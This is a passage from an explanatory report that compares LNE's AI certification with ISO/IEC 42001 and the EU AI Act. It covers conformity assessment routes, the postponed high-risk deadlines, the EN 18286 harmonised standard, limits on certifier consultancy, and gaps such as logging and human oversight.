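Two larger sets of rules have appeared since LNE published its standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023, and the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. LNE sells certification against both ISO/IEC 42001 and its own standard, and recommends both certifications as preparation for the Act.

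### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct and review its work with AI. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and, separately, how they could affect individuals, groups and society. It acts on the findings, audits itself and reports the results to management.

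An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risks, under nine headings that include data, suppliers and information for users. Not all of them are compulsory. An organisation decides which measures its own risks call for, then checks them against the annex for omissions. It then writes a "statement of applicability", listing the controls it has adopted and its reason for leaving out each of the others. The auditor checks that the adopted controls exist and work.

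For the insurer whose chatbot runs on another company's model, the main risk is that the chatbot misinforms customers about their cover. One ISO/IEC 42001 control would require the insurer to settle which responsibilities are its own and which belong to the model's owner. Another would require logs, at least while the chatbot is in use, so that the insurer can trace a wrong answer. The insurer could exclude some of the controls on development data because it does not train any models. LNE's AgrifoodTEF listing for the ISO certificate, *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, includes supplier management among the key controls, which the published summaries of the LNE standard do not mention.

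ISO/IEC 42001 is much less detailed on engineering than the LNE standard. It requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, and by what criteria, but does not specify what the tests must cover. The LNE standard requires results by subgroup, robustness tests and repeatable measurements. For the road-defect detector, an ISO auditor would ask whether the company had a validation procedure and followed it, while an LNE auditor would have grounds to ask for the detector's wet-road figure.

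ISO/IEC 42001 is also open to more organisations than LNE's own certificate, which is for those that develop, supply or integrate AI. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software but builds none can obtain the ISO certificate.

National standards bodies agreed on ISO/IEC 42001 through a joint committee of ISO and IEC, whereas LNE wrote its standard with a group of 13 members. Certifiers in many countries offer the ISO certificate, so applicants can compare prices and foreign buyers are more likely to recognise it. Only LNE certifies against the LNE standard. According to its 2024 leaflet, LNE also belongs to the ISO/IEC committee on AI and to the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act.

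### What each certificate adds

On its web page *ISO 42001 certification*, LNE invites clients to get both certifications together. The audits are easy to combine because both schemes follow the same steps and three-year cycle.

The ISO certificate adds supplier management, responsible use and the assessment of impacts on people. A bank planning to use a model to find customers for an expensive loan would have to consider how the loan might affect them, but the standard would not stop it from going ahead. The LNE certificate adds scrutiny of training data and test methods. A company that trains its own models therefore benefits from both certificates, but LNE's is less useful to one that builds on models trained by others.

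Suppliers measure the performance, robustness, ethics and explainability of their own AI solutions. LNE's process certificate therefore cannot reliably demonstrate the levels achieved, although LNE writes that it does. A company certified under both the LNE standard and ISO/IEC 42001 has had its processes audited twice, but neither audit includes an independent test of its products.

### Can LNE prepare a client and then certify it?

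LNE offers to help clients prepare for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, "to optimise your chances of success". It provides technical and regulatory assistance and a trial audit, which it calls a blank audit. International rules limit the help a certifier may offer, because a certifier that advises a client and then judges the result is partly judging its own work.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. According to ASN's *Technologies de l'information*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, it adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under these rules, a certifier may not provide consultancy on a management system it certifies. Consultancy means helping to set up or run the system, for example by writing procedures or giving the client specific solutions. It does not include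 general training or explaining what a requirement means.

LNE says its assistance consists of presenting the standards and their requirements to help clients "understand and implement them". It may explain the requirements, but it may help clients implement them only through general advice. LNE could tell the insurer what a statement of applicability is for, but it could not certify the insurer's controls if it had chosen them.

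A trial audit can also stay within the rules if LNE reports the gaps it finds and leaves the remedies to the client. For example, LNE could report that the insurer has no record of checking its model supplier, but should not draft the missing procedure. However, ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to carry out internal audits, and if the insurer used LNE's trial audit as its internal audit, LNE would normally have to wait two years before certifying the insurer.

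Nothing in LNE's description shows that it breaks these rules. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids certifiers from suggesting that certification will be easier for clients of a particular consultancy, so the phrase about chances of success is acceptable only if the assistance LNE sells is not consultancy. A client should ask for a written statement of what the assistance includes.

### Accreditation

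In France, Cofrac (Comité français d'accréditation) assesses certifiers' competence and impartiality and accredits them for named schemes. Accreditation for information security, for example, does not cover AI. Cofrac would assess a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 using ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. A scheme for certifying processes, such as LNE's own, would normally come under ISO/IEC 17065.

LNE does not mention Cofrac accreditation on its web page for either certificate or in its 2024 leaflet. The closest thing to a claim is a remark in the AgrifoodTEF listing that LNE's process certification follows "the international accreditation steps", but a certifier can follow such steps without being examined by an accreditation body. Certifiers usually advertise accreditation when they have it, so a buyer should assume that neither scheme is accredited unless LNE can show the accreditation in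 Cofrac's public register.

An accreditation body also checks that a certifier keeps its consultancy separate from its certification. Without accreditation, clients depend on LNE's own safeguards, and state inspectors have criticised how its ethics committee reports.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Article 43 sets the assessment procedure for each case.

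| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III, other than biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards in full | Emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where it has not | Emotion recognition | A notified body |
| Product covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I | AI in a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

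Under the Act's internal control procedure, the provider does the assessment, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

A notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can demand the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own, which an LNE process audit does not involve.

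*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July 2026. It requires assessment on the product route to also cover the provider's quality management system, so a medical-device maker's notified body will look at some of the same practices as an LNE auditor.

The regulation also removed machinery from the list of products that follow the Act's own procedure. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The change probably affects companies such as Arcure, a member of LNE's working group, whose cameras detect pedestrians near industrial vehicles.

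### The new dates

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It said that technical standards and the national authorities that have to supervise the rules were behind schedule.

Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

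A three-year LNE certificate issued in December 2026 would therefore still be valid when both sets of requirements begin to apply. Companies can use either of LNE's certificates to have their methods checked before the law requires it. In their testimonial for LNE, Matthieu Capron and Aymen Shabou of Crédit Agricole's DataLab call their certified method an essential step in preparing for the Act.

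### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

The Act describes the results it requires in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, which harmonised standards turn into working requirements. Under Article 40, once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority can still show that the system falls short, but the provider no longer has to prove from scratch that its method was good enough.

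EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first of these standards for high-risk AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (30 July 2026). They say it gives companies a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the harmonised standard took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

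The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the whole part of the Act that includes Article 17. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as a way to show conformity with Article 17, because the standard was written for that article and the Commission has cited it.

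Biometrics providers can choose their assessment route only when harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the requirements, including those on risk, data and accuracy. One cited standard is not enough, so a notified body has to do the assessment until the rest are available.

Article 17 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires a provider's quality management system to be proportionate to the size of its organisation, but still rigorous enough to keep its high-risk systems compliant. The amendments also let small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. LNE has announced no equivalent for its own standard.

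### Do the certificates have legal effect?

An LNE or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect in a conformity assessment under the AI Act. It does not give a presumption of conformity or replace internal control or assessment by a notified body.

In May 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act's final text, and the standard stayed out of the harmonised set. One reason for the mismatch is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose controls to suit its own risks and aims, while the Act sets duties to protect other people. The LNE standard is even further from having legal effect because it is one laboratory's own scheme, not a European standard.

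Legislators state explicitly when they want a certificate or another law to count toward compliance with the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Legislators wrote no such rule for LNE's certificate or ISO/IEC 42001.

The presumption of conformity would come from conforming to EN 18286, and a certificate against that standard would only be evidence of conformity. An LNE or ISO certificate can be useful evidence in the same loose sense, since a supplier can reuse its test reports, data records and risk analyses in the file that the Act requires.

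These certificates may matter more where the Act does not require an outside assessor. Under Article 43, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess its own compliance, so an LNE audit would give its customers an outside opinion. An audit would do the same for AI that is not high-risk, which probably includes the road-defect detector.

### Is LNE a notified body?

LNE writes that its approach helps clients document their AI systems and "facilitate" validation "with a notified body". Its pages on AI certification do not claim that LNE is itself a notified body under the AI Act. Before approaching LNE, a company that needs a notified body should check the Commission's public database to see whether LNE is designated and for which types of AI system.

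GMED, an LNE subsidiary, is a notified body under medical device law, which is not the same as being designated under the AI Act. The Act's amended Article 43 lets bodies designated under such product laws assess high-risk AI in those products for a transitional period, if their existing designation shows that they meet certain requirements, including independence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Any such power would belong to GMED and cover only medical devices, and it would not turn LNE's process certificate into a conformity assessment.

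If LNE did seek designation, its assistance business would need even clearer limits. The Act bars notified bodies from any activity that could compromise their independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

### The LNE standard beside the Act

The table compares the LNE standard with the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The marks are based on published summaries of the standard, mainly those by Delaborde and by Hussain and colleagues, so "absent" means absent from those summaries.

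| Article | Main requirement of the Act | Closest LNE requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduce risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life | Risk analyses before development and after evaluation | Partly covered |
| 10, data | Use representative data; find and correct bias | Checks on representativeness, origin, annotation and gaps; search for possible bias | Partly covered |
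| 11, technical documentation | Keep a file with prescribed contents | Records of design, data, model and tests | Partly covered |
| 12, logs | System records events automatically while running | None; the archiving rule concerns models and tools | Absent |
| 13, information for deployers | Explain purpose, performance, limits, oversight and logs | Product sheet and user documentation | Partly covered |
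| 14, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | None; tests with users serve another purpose | Absent |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each | Tests of performance, robustness and attacks, against agreed targets | Partly covered |
| 17, quality management | Written system that includes legal compliance, suppliers and incident reports | Four documented processes with resources and reviews | Partly covered |
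| 72, monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Customer feedback and upkeep of performance | Partly covered |

The closest match is on data, where the summaries are missing little except a duty to correct bias. The gaps in logs and human oversight are more serious because a provider has to build both features into the system. A company that discovered these gaps after its LNE audit might have to redesign its product.

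A general requirement to account for regulation narrows these gaps. Delaborde includes "verification of regulatory requirements" in evaluation, and LNE's web page lists legal requirements among the specifications. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a certified supplier of a high-risk system should therefore include logs and human oversight in its specifications and check for them. But this requirement covers the whole Act without explaining how to comply, so the result depends on whether the supplier and the auditor know the law.

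The drafters could hardly have done better in 2021. The Commission published its first proposal for the Act on 21 April, probably five days before LNE opened its public consultation, and legislators spent the next three years changing it.

LNE's marketing is harder to excuse. The AgrifoodTEF listing states that the process certificate "is in accordance with" the Act's requirements on "the transparency of technical documentation and AI processes". The relevant provisions are Article 11, on technical documentation, and Article 13, on what a provider must tell the organisations that deploy its system.

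The product sheet covers intended use, performance, limits, maintenance and risks, all of which Article 13 of the AI Act also requires. But Article 13 also requires providers to explain how people can oversee the system, how to interpret its output where relevant, and how to collect and use its logs. The published description of the product sheet mentions none of these, and the technical file has similar gaps. Under Article 50, a separate transparency duty, people must generally be told when they are dealing with a machine. That duty has applied since August 2026 and would cover the insurer's chatbot whether or not the chatbot is high-risk.

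LNE could fairly say that its certificate helps a supplier prepare much of the information that Articles 11 and 13 require. The claim that it accords with the Act's transparency requirements is too strong, and a supplier who relied on that claim could omit required information. The same listing, still online in 2026, describes the European rules as "applicable by 2024".
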